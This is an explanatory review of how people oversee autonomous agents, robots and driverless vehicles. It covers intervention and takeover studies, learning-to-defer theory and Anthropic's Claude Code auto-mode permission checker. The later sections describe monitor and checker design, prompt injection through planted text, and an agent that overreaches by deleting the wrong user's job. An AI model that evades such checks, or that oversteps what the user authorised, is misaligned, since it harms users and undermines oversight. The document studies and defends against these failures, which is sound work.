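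A program like this could rely on the dependable helpers and never detect that the robot had improved. Lin and colleagues therefore force it to leave the robot unassisted for short periods. These periods get longer after the robot passes several in a row and shorter if it strays too far or a safety failure occurs. A person can override everything with a hand controller.

The researchers compared four methods on one robot arm and five tasks, such as plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. After training, each method had 60 attempts at each task.

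| Method | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

AutoSERL automates corrections using a single demonstration. UniIntervene, the predecessor of UniIntervene++, learns when to intervene before training begins and doesn't adapt afterwards.

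The 0.77% is impressive, but it counts only the training steps that a person controlled, not the time that a person spent watching. Interventions of all kinds took up 56% of training steps. UniIntervene++ automated nearly all of them, handling routine corrections and leaving the dangerous moments to the person. Human takeovers came mostly early in training, when the robot could get into unsafe states, so somebody still had to be ready to step in.

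Better timing also explains only part of the success. On two of the tasks, Lin and colleagues replaced the learned choice of controller with a random choice at fixed odds. Success fell from 88% to 75% on one and from 85% to 80% on the other. When they removed CodePolicy, success fell to zero on both, so having a workable plan for each task mattered far more than knowing exactly when to use it.

### When people take over from web agents

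Guo and colleagues studied what people do when they can step in at any time. Twenty people each did 20 tasks in a web browser with an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami within a budget, and participants chose the other ten. The software highlighted each action the agent proposed, and the person could let the agent continue, pause it or take over.

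The researchers described each participant with four measures:

- **Frequency** is the number of takeovers divided by the total number of steps.
- **Intensity** is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps.
- **Position** is how far through the run the human steps come on average, where 1 is the last step.
- **Handback rate** is the share of takeovers after which the agent acts again.

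If a person takes over for step 7 of the eight-step server run and then lets the agent finish, the frequency is 1/8, the intensity 1/7, the position 0.875 and the handback rate 1.

On the set tasks, the average run had 7.1 agent steps and 1.6 human steps. On the tasks people chose themselves, it had 6.1 and 0.9. (These averages imply about 500 human steps in all, although the paper gives a total of 1,476.)

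Participants fell into four groups. "Hands-off" users almost never stepped in. "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users stepped in often, also rather late, and traded control back and forth with the agent. "Collaborative" users made short, early corrections and consistently handed control back. For irreversible actions, the collaborative pattern looks the most promising, because a late takeover may come after the action has been taken.

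People said they stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop or couldn't operate a drop-down menu. Often they had left a detail out of the instructions, such as which brand of toothpaste they wanted, and realised it only when they saw what the agent did. Some stopped the agent to prevent a mistake, especially one they couldn't undo.

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when people would take over, and report that accuracy rose by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. Their best model went from 23.9% to 85.3%. But people took over at only 37 of the 251 test steps, so a program that never predicts a takeover also scores 85.3%. Before training, the model predicted a takeover at about 220 steps and caught 34 of the 37. After training, it predicted 16 and caught eight, so it raised far fewer false alarms but missed most of the takeovers.

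In a follow-up, the agent asked for help only when a model predicted that a person would take over. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had rated the earlier version. However, 12 of the 16 had never used the earlier version, and the ratings covered things such as effort and sense of control, not harm prevented. The method also poses a safety problem because a model trained on takeovers learns when people actually step in, so the agent will also fail to ask for help with mistakes that people overlook.

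### Remote supervision of driverless vehicles

Because one person has to cover many vehicles, driverless taxi companies have largely given up on continuous watching. Instead, vehicles send requests to a remote person when they need help, an arrangement discussed mainly in the next section.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The fleet was giving over 400,000 rides a week. Waymo operated in six US cities at the time, and by August it was in 15 cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

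This ratio is possible because the vehicle handles urgent decisions itself. A working group at the seminar that Langer and colleagues organised divided decisions the same way. In its scenario, the remote person mostly makes planning decisions (such as choosing a route), calls in a response team, or puts the vehicle into a safe state. At 35 miles per hour, a car covers about 250 metres during the 16-second server takeover, so a remote person cannot prevent a crash that way.

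In letters to US Senator Edward Markey, the companies described how their staff help vehicles remotely. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, said its staff can give information and advice but cannot drive. Waymo said its assistants answer questions and suggest paths around obstacles, usually within seconds, while the car keeps driving and can reject the advice. The car resolves most of its requests before anyone answers. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had used it only in training. Markey's office reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that Tesla goes further and lets staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. None of the seven companies that Markey asked would disclose how often people help their vehicles.

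The scheme depends on the vehicle being able to reach a safe state by itself. The industry calls this state a "minimal risk condition", and reaching it usually means pulling over. If nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's trucks, the truck is supposed to pull safely off the freeway. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can get off the road without help.

Stopping can also be the wrong choice. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted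 that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to sort out if remote staff handle each car separately. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

A person can also turn a safe situation into a dangerous one. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport safety investigator. Nobody was hurt. The assistant worked in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines was not the cause. The car was able to reject bad advice but did not reject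 this answer.

Pausing usually puts the server agent in a safe state, but not in the altered example, where other programs keep overwriting the invoices after the agent stops.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

The main objection to this view comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a process leaves people with the parts that designers could not automate and the job of monitoring the rest. She cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators' skills also fade without practice, yet they have to take over when the situation is unusual and requires more skill than normal.

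Later researchers called this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Endsley and Kiris tested it in 1995 by having people do a navigation task with help from an automated adviser, which then failed. People who had understood less of the situation took longer to decide what to do after the failure. The researchers thought the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

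This makes a reliable agent harder to oversee. If the server agent has run well for three weeks, the person watching has had three weeks of practice at seeing nothing wrong. When it picks "archive", they may not notice, and may no longer remember which folders matter. The times for noticing and understanding both grow, and the time before the harm stays the same. (Whether people who use AI agents also lose skills in their own work comes up in the section on false assurance.)

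Supporters reply that good design can keep people alert and capable. Endsley and Kiris's results partly support this, since people stayed more aware of the situation when they had more control over the task. A person who chooses the folders and lets the agent do the deleting would probably catch more mistakes than one who watches it do both.

Better handover information should help the remote person understand a problem faster. Langer and colleagues' working group recommended telling that person where the vehicle is, what type it is, why it needs help and what the options are, perhaps as a fixed list of choices. This is expert opinion, and the school bus case is a reason for caution, because the assistant there answered a clear, simple question incorrectly.

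Remote assistants at Waymo get practice by training on recordings of real events, and they must pass a test for each type of request and recertify every six months. Handling requests from a whole fleet also gives them more to do than watching one car would. Regulators have also begun to require training. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules in April. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reported that they include licensing and training standards for remote drivers and assistants.

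Training of this kind very likely helps, but the public evidence doesn't show how much. An outside auditor confirmed in 2025 that Waymo's programme followed the industry's recommended practice. That finding doesn't show how often its assistants give the right answer. Waymo says it tracks their correctness, but its letter gives no error rate.

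## The case for the system deciding when to ask

Waymo's remote assistants can cover a whole fleet only because the cars ask for help when they need it. Supporters of this approach argue that, because human attention is scarce, other AI agents should also do most of the work alone and call on a person where that makes the most difference. Researchers use the term *deferral* for handing a decision to a person.

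An agent that decides for itself when to ask can take the circumstances into account, which a fixed list of risky commands can't. In the altered server example, it could ask before putting unread files at risk of being overwritten. The person also doesn't have to watch the whole run, which removes the problem of sustained attention that Bainbridge described, though not the loss of practice.

All of this depends on the agent asking at the right moments, and most of the research is about how to find them.

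### Deferring a single decision

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, studied systems that either make a prediction, such as a diagnosis from an X-ray, or pass the case to an expert. For a case $x$ with correct answer $y$, let $h(x)$ be the machine's answer and $m$ the expert's. Let $r(x)$ be 1 if the machine defers and 0 if it doesn't. The expected cost of the whole arrangement is

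$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(x, y, h(x))\,\mathbf{1}_{r(x)=0} + \ell_{\text{exp}}(x, y, m)\,\mathbf{1}_{r(x)=1}\,\big].$$

The first term is the cost of the machine's mistakes on the cases it keeps. The second is the cost of the cases it hands over, which can include the expert's mistakes as well as the expert's time. The machine should therefore defer when

$$\text{expected cost of its own choice} > \text{expected cost of the person's choice} + \text{cost of asking}.$$

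*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives an equivalent condition, which is that asking is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the expert's fee. If all mistakes are equally bad and asking is free, the system only has to compare its own chance of being right with the expert's.

The case the machine is least sure about may therefore be the wrong one to defer. Suppose the server agent must decide whether to delete two folders. The penalty is 100 for a mistake and 2 for asking.

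| Folder | Agent is right | Person is right | Cost if agent decides | Cost if agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tmp_old" | 55% | 52% | 45 | 50 |
| "archive" | 90% | 99% | 10 | 3 |

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete two folders, "tmp_old" and "archive". It is unsure about "tmp_old", but nobody remembers what that folder was for, so asking about it would waste the person's time. The agent is fairly confident that it can delete "archive", but the bookkeeper knows exactly what is in it. An agent that asked whenever its confidence fell below 80% would ask about "tmp_old" and delete "archive" without asking.

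Mozannar and Sontag also showed that training the machine first and adding deferral afterwards can be a mistake. In their example, the cases fall into two groups. The expert is perfect on the larger group, and the machine can only separate answers with a straight line. If the machine is trained alone, it has to fit both groups with one line and fits neither. If it learns to predict and defer together, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit only the smaller one, where a straight line works.

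### Why one-off deferral fails in a sequence

These methods ignore the later consequences of each decision. In the altered server example, a rule for one-off decisions gives the agent no reason to ask at step 2, because the harm from its mistake appears only later.

In *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, Rayan and Tewari (2025) studied a related problem in models that produce long outputs one piece at a time. An error early in the output can lead to errors in everything after it, but handing the whole output to an expert is expensive. They trained systems to defer either single pieces or everything from a chosen point onwards. On news summaries and the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), both methods balanced cost and accuracy better than deferring the whole output. The expert here can be a more capable program, but the same two options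 make sense with a person. The server agent could ask about one folder or hand over the rest of the clean-up.

### Asking now or one step later

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) proposes Sequential Learning-to-Defer, a method for sequences of decisions. At each step, it compares deferring now with waiting one more step, assuming that the system can still defer later.

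Let $V_{\text{expert now}}(s)$ be the expected total reward from state $s$ if the expert makes this decision, and $V_{\text{machine now}}(s)$ the expected total if the machine makes it. After this step, both follow the same mixture of machine and expert decisions. If $c$ is the cost of deferring, the machine defers when

$$P\big(V_{\text{machine now}}(s) < V_{\text{expert now}}(s) - c\big) > \tau.$$

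The probability reflects uncertainty about how the environment works. The machine draws many plausible models of the environment from past records, calculates the values of deferring now and of waiting in each, and finds the share of models in which deferring now has the higher value. It defers if that share is above the threshold $\tau$. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards because the value of waiting depends on where the machine would defer later.

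In the server example, suppose the value is the chance that the invoices survive, with a penalty of 0.05 for asking. In the original version, asking at step 2 might give a value of 0.99, or 0.94 after the penalty. Waiting one step might give 0.98, since the agent can still ask at any point before the deletion, so the agent carries on. In the altered version, waiting one step exposes the invoices to overwriting and might lower the value to 0.4, so the agent asks at step 2, provided its model of the server is right.

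Joshi and colleagues tested this in four settings:

- **A small artificial world** with eight states and 15 steps. One state carried a penalty, and the machine's policy made mistakes in three earlier states that raised the chance of reaching it. Partway through, the better of the two actions switched.
- **A simulator of type 1 diabetes**, with a treatment decision every 15 minutes for 24 hours. The simulated patient's body gradually changed into another patient's, so a policy that suited the first patient stopped working.
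- **Two studies of HIV treatment**, using records of 32,960 patients over an average of 14 years. In the first, the machine could defer to the second-line therapy that guidelines recommend when the virus may have become resistant. In the second, it could defer to a therapy that clinicians had suggested for a different subtype of the virus.

The table gives the total reward in each setting, where higher is better. The last row gives the share of steps at which Sequential Learning-to-Defer handed over the decision.

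| | Artificial world | Diabetes | HIV, first study | HIV, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Expert policy alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| Mozannar and Sontag's method | 6.4 | −15.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Sequential Learning-to-Defer | 8.0 | 36.9 | 14.8 | 8.8 |
| Share of steps deferred | 51% | 40% | 34% | 46% |

The combination scored higher than the expert policy alone in all four settings, although the margin in the first HIV study is within the error range. Mozannar and Sontag's one-off method did worse than the machine alone in two of the four. In the artificial world, where asking did not lower the score, the sequential method deferred in the three states where the machine's mistakes began. A version based only on the immediate reward deferred when it had already reached the penalty. Looking ahead mattered much less in the diabetes simulator,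 where the effects of a treatment show up quickly, and the immediate-reward version scored 36.8, almost the same as the full method.

The method can also give the expert some information about why it deferred. It splits its uncertainty about the outcome into a part that more data could reduce and a part that comes from chance in the environment. In one diabetes run, the reducible part was about 1% of the total, so collecting more records would have reduced the uncertainty very little.

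These results show that timing matters, but not that the method saves much human attention. Deferring 34% to 51% of decisions would mean hundreds of questions in a run of 1,000 steps. The "experts" were fixed policies, either learned by a program or taken from treatment guidelines, and no patient received treatment this way.

### Avoiding catastrophe with a limited number of questions

Joshi and colleagues maximise an expected total, in which a good result can make up for a bad one, but this doesn't hold for an irreversible disaster. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead study what an agent can guarantee if its only aim is to avoid catastrophe and it can ask an overseer, whom they call a *mentor*, a limited number of questions.

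In each round $t$, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Because these risks compound, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe over $T$ rounds is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

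If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, the agent's *regret* is how far it falls short of the mentor:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

As $T$ grows, a successful agent's expected regret and the share of rounds in which it asks both approach zero.

This is much stricter than the usual standard in this field, which requires only that the *average* loss per round approach zero. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds has an error rate of only 0.1%, but if each mistake has a 1% chance of being fatal, its chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 23,000.

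The agent also gets less information than usual. It never sees the payoffs, because nobody can observe the probability of a disaster, only whether one happened. To make up for this, Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: an action that the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, for some constant $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

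### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Plaut and colleagues began by proving that any agent that asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds will, in some situations, have regret approaching 1. In these situations, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, while the mentor would be certain to avoid one.

The proof divides the possible inputs into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and a coin flip determines which. Asking in one section therefore reveals nothing about the others. The wrong action carries a small danger that is greatest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at the edges, so that local generalization still holds.

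Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and let $L = 1$. Even if every question falls in a different section, 90% of the sections get none. The agent has to guess there and chooses wrongly in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong choice carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving them all is

$$e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000} \approx 0.00001.$$

The proof uses more sections than questions but fewer than rounds. The agent could ask once in every section if there were fewer sections than questions. With as many sections as rounds, the wrong choices would be so mild that an agent could get every one wrong and still have about a 61% chance of survival.

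This result rules out a general-purpose method that makes any agent safe on any task with a few questions. It applies to the worst case, though, and a real mentor's decisions aren't set by 10,000 coin flips.

### When the mentor's behaviour is learnable

The negative result depends on the mentor's behaviour having no pattern to learn. Plaut and colleagues' positive result assumes that the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods.

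One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of answers. For example, a class might contain every policy of the form "delete files older than a certain age", where only the age varies. For a single file, one policy deletes it and another keeps it. For two files of different ages, no policy in the class keeps the older and deletes the newer, so the VC dimension is 1. In the coin-flip construction, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

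The result holds if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are not too concentrated on particular points. It also holds for any sequence of inputs if the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure of simplicity.

Their algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. In outline, each round goes like this:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each of a finite set of policies that the mentor might be following.
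2. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor regardless of the situation and reduces the weight of every policy that would have answered differently.
3. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action that the policy recommends.
4. It searches its saved answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that same action.
5. If even that situation is too different, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and saves the answer. If not, it takes the recommended action.

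The learning method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how bad each one can be. The agent can make a mistake without asking only if the mentor took the same action in a similar situation, so by local generalization the mistake can't be very dangerous. Multiplying the two limits gives a bound on the total added risk.

For inputs with a single feature, such as a file's age, a million rounds would give roughly 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most about 0.01%. The total is at most about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. As the number of rounds grows, the agent makes more mistakes, but it also sets a stricter standard for what counts as familiar, and the total risk falls.

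The number of questions stays limited because a bounded space can hold only so many situations that are all unlike one another. The proof is harder than this because the agent may ask about both of two similar situations if it proposes different actions in them. In the single-feature example, the agent would still ask roughly 100,000 questions, or one for every ten rounds.

The guarantee is only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor. If the mentor would eventually delete the invoices too, the agent can delete them and still meet the guarantee. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can find a mentor who is almost always safe for some use of AI, it may be better to avoid that use.

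### Agents that also have a job to do

An agent that aims only to avoid catastrophe could leave every file in place, but the company also wants 40 gigabytes freed. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to agents that seek a reward in a world where some actions can't be undone.

A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no prior knowledge can't tell which is which, and trying one to find out may commit it to that outcome permanently.

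Many earlier guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can always recover or start again. Others judge the agent only against what was still possible after its mistakes. By that standard, an agent in Hell does perfectly well, because every action there is equally bad. The 2025 paper starts the agent and the mentor in the same state, lets each follow its own path, and compares their total rewards:

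$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g_1 + \dots + g_T) - (r_1 + \dots + r_T)\big].$$

Here $g_t$ and $r_t$ are the rewards the mentor and the agent receive at step $t$, each on its own path. An agent that loses the invoices at step 7 is penalized for every later step where it could have used them.

The proof has three stages, each of which turns a method for an easier problem into one for a harder problem:

- **From constant feedback to occasional feedback.** The starting point is a standard method that learns the right answer after every round. The agent instead asks in a random sample of rounds and learns only from those. It makes more mistakes as a result, by a factor that depends on how rarely it asks.
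- **From occasional feedback to avoiding catastrophe.** The agent also asks whenever the situation is unfamiliar, as in the 2024 algorithm.
- **From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** This stage leaves the algorithm unchanged. The proof counts any move towards worse states than the mentor would have reached as a kind of catastrophe. If the total chance of such moves is small enough, the agent loses little even if each one costs it all later reward.

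Under standard learning assumptions, the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking both approach zero, even with infinitely many possible states (Theorem 10). Earlier guarantees for irreversible worlds where the agent can get outside help covered only a finite number of states, so the agent could in principle ask about every one.

Plaut and colleagues say plainly that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. With $n$ features, both the total shortfall and the number of questions grow roughly as

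$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

With one feature, the agent would ask at most about 32,000 questions in a million steps, or 3% of steps. With ten features, the limit rises to about 534,000, or 53%. Over a billion steps with ten features, it is still 39%. Ten features is very few for a file server, let alone a city street. The researchers expect that giving the agent a set of examples at the start would reduce these limits considerably.

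### A practical rule with a budget

Robotics researchers have built simpler systems that ask for help. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, trained robots with a method descended from DAgger, in which the robot decides when a person should take over. It asks for help in two kinds of situation:

- **Novel ones.** The robot trains several versions of its policy on different samples of the human demonstrations. If they disagree strongly about what to do, the situation is probably unlike anything in the data.
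- **Risky ones.** A second network estimates the chance that the robot will complete its task from here. The risk is 1 minus that estimate. This catches familiar but delicate moments, such as fitting a ring over a peg.

The person sets a budget, for example 1% of steps. The robot then places its thresholds so that only the top 1% of the situations it has visited count as novel, and likewise for risk. It takes control back when its own choice of action is close to the person's and the estimated risk is below a stricter threshold. The stricter threshold makes each takeover longer but avoids rapid switching back and forth. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

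$$B = C \times (t_{\text{switch}} + I),$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers, $t_{\text{switch}}$ the time lost in switching, and $I$ the length of each takeover. If switching takes 20 steps, ten takeovers of five steps cost 250 steps and five takeovers of 15 steps cost only 175.

In a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, robots trained this way succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts. Robots trained with HG-DAgger, where a watching person chooses when to step in, succeeded in 57. When the robots could ask for help after training, both methods succeeded in all 20 attempts. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test lowered success without help to 49 out of 100. The method took more human work during training, with about 44 human actions per successful attempt compared with 20 for HG-DAgger.

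The best evidence that the system should decide when to ask comes from a study in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots. The robots completed 5.1 tasks on average when people watched all three continuously (HG-DAgger), and 9.2 when people played a card-matching game until a robot asked for help (ThriftyDAgger). People also stepped in less often with ThriftyDAgger. The study was small and used a simulated peg task, but it shows that answering requests can work better than watching continuously, even for people who have something else to do.

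The budget limits how often the robot asks, regardless of how much danger there is. If 3% of situations are dangerous and the risk threshold makes the robot ask in only 1%, it will handle most of the dangerous ones alone unless they are also novel. "Risk" here means the chance of failing to finish the task. The server agent would therefore count as low risk if it was very likely to free its 40 gigabytes, even if it deleted the only copy of the invoices.

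### If the person is wrong or slow

Most deferral methods assume that the expert is equally reliable all day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. If we consider only healthy scans, a machine that clears 77% of them should defer to the radiologists in the early morning but not in the late morning.

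Mou and colleagues therefore make the rule depend on time. The machine defers if the expert's chance of being right *now* is at least as high as its own. A network estimates that chance from the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. This worked consistently better than ordinary deferral on image labelling, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the experts were simulated.

The method needs somebody to find out whether the expert was right. In the server example, that may not happen until an accountant asks for the invoices. The machine also sees the expert's performance only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it may not notice when she has recovered. Plaut and colleagues' theorems have a similar weakness, since they assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy and so don't cover a mentor whose decisions change as she tires.

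The theorems also assume that the mentor answers before the agent acts. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study what happens when questions have to queue. The cost in each round is

$$k_{\text{wait}}\,Q + k_{\text{review}}\,D + k_{\text{error}}\,(1 - D)\,W.$$

Here $Q$ is the number of questions waiting, $D$ is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't, and $W$ is 1 if its own answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The three constants are the penalties for keeping a question waiting, for an expert's review, and for a wrong answer. The system should defer when the expected penalty for answering by itself exceeds the full penalty for deferring, which includes the delay to later questions. For example, if the penalty for a wrong answer is 100 and the system is 90% likely to be right, the expected penalty for answering is 10. The system should defer if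 the full penalty for deferring is 4, and answer by itself if a longer queue has raised that penalty to 15.

The system must also learn how far to trust its confidence, and it gets feedback only on the questions it defers. If it becomes overconfident early, it stops asking and no longer gets the feedback that would correct it. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having it assume the lowest accuracy that the evidence reasonably allows, so it asks more at first. In a test with medical exam questions, taking the queue into account greatly reduced the loss when experts were slow and made no difference when they kept up.

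This approach has a serious drawback for irreversible actions. The system accepts more mistakes as the queue grows, and when the queue is full it has to use its own answer. That may be fine for exam questions, but a server agent that can't reach anybody should leave the folder alone. Waiting can cause problems too, as it did for Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut, because they were standing in traffic.

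### If similar situations are not alike

Local generalization may be the hardest assumption to satisfy. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one applies to the other. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a good description of the two cases would have to treat them as quite different. Their agent doesn't need the full description, but it does need to measure perfectly how similar two situations are. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. (How well language-model agents recognise that they need help is the subject of a later section.)

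The theory also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its situation, and the server agent can't. Suppose last month it asked about a folder called "archive" on another server, and the bookkeeper told it to go ahead because there was a backup. This month's folder has the same name, kinds of file and old dates, but no backup. The agent can't see that difference, so it has good reason to think it already knows the answer, and it deletes the invoices without asking.

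## The case for an automated checker within limits people set

An agent that decides when to ask a person can fail without knowing it, as the server agent does when it mistakes this month's "archive" for last month's. Supporters of automated checking would rather not depend on the agent's judgement. They want a person to decide once, with time to think, what the agent may access or change. A permission checker would then apply that decision at every step, without tiring and even while the person is asleep.

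People may also make better decisions in advance. Nobody can investigate a folder in two seconds, but an administrator writing the limits beforehand can ask the bookkeeper which folders matter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans and only 3% of its approval prompts, which is some evidence that people think harder about larger decisions. But a plan gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch more dangers.

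*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) adds an argument for keeping the checker separate from the agent. Developers train the agent to finish tasks, so it may treat a request for permission as one more obstacle. The checker only has to decide whether an action should run.

### Which actions reach the checker

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user asking an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared cluster of computers and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic tuned the checker mainly to stop cases like this, where the agent is trying to help but goes too far or misunderstands what it is about to affect. The checker also has to stop *prompt injection*, in which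 text planted in a file or web page hijacks the agent.

Most actions never reach the checker. The user's rules settle some, and reading files or editing them inside the working folder usually needs no review. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder generally go to the checker. Some deletions are so dangerous that they go to a person instead. If the agent tries to delete the user's home directory from a terminal session, for example, the program asks the user and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

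In the server example, the agent can list the folders and write its script without review, but when it tries to run the script at step 7, the script goes to the checker first. By default, the checker blocks actions that would irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session, unless the user specifically asked for that. "Clear old files" doesn't mention "archive", so the checker should block the deletion.

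The altered example is harder because the edit gets no review if the agent marks "archive" as scratch space in an ordinary settings file in its working folder. Anthropic exempts such edits because developers can inspect and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier copies of code. Version control can restore the settings file, but not invoices that another program has overwritten.

### What the checker reads

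The checker reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions other than simple lookups. It doesn't read the agent's explanations or the results of its actions.

Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user has already approved something. It removes the results so that a hostile web page can't influence the checker directly. A separate program scans the results for signs of prompt injection and warns the agent.

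Without this material, if the agent cancels job "abc123", the checker can't tell whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up. On the server, it never sees the list of files in "archive". But when Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results, the checker did worse at spotting overeager actions, possibly because it had more to read and the agent's framing influenced its decision. When it saw only the actions, it missed fewer dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

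The checker reads the contents of a script the agent has written. This helps at step 7, where a person might see only the script's name in an approval prompt.

### Two stages, and what happens after a block

Careful reasoning about every action would be slow and expensive, so the checker works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding.

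Among 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. At those rates, of 1,000 harmless actions, the checker would send about 85 to the second stage and block four. The second stage also lets through a few dangerous actions that the first had caught.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. The user can review the blocked action and allow a retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return until the user approves an action. These thresholds also limit how long a misbehaving agent can keep trying variations. If nobody is available to answer, Anthropic's program keeps the action blocked but lets the agent continue with other work.

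The user can also lift many blocks by naming the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can delete things" isn't enough, but "Delete the archive folder" probably is. If the user doesn't realise that the folder contains invoices, the agent will delete those too. The checker keeps the agent within its *authorisation scope*, the set of targets and actions the user has permitted for the task, but it can't determine whether the user should have permitted them.

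### How people set the limits

Users and administrators write instructions to the checker in ordinary prose, much as they would describe their systems to a new engineer. Anthropic sorts these into four levels:

1. *Hard denials* block an action even if the user has asked for it.
2. *Soft denials* block an action unless an exception or a specific request covers it.
3. *Exceptions* allow routine actions that a soft denial would otherwise block.
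4. *The user's specific request* can override any soft denial that remains.

The built-in hard denial covers sending private data to outsiders. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The server's administrator could add another hard denial: "Never delete or overwrite anything in archive, which holds our only copies of past invoices."

Other rules govern where data may go. By default, the checker trusts the working folder and the online code stores connected to it when the session began. Everything else counts as external until somebody lists it as trusted. The checker distinguishes passwords and other secrets from confidential material, and checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Confidential code may go to the team's private store, but passwords may not go to a store just because it is private.

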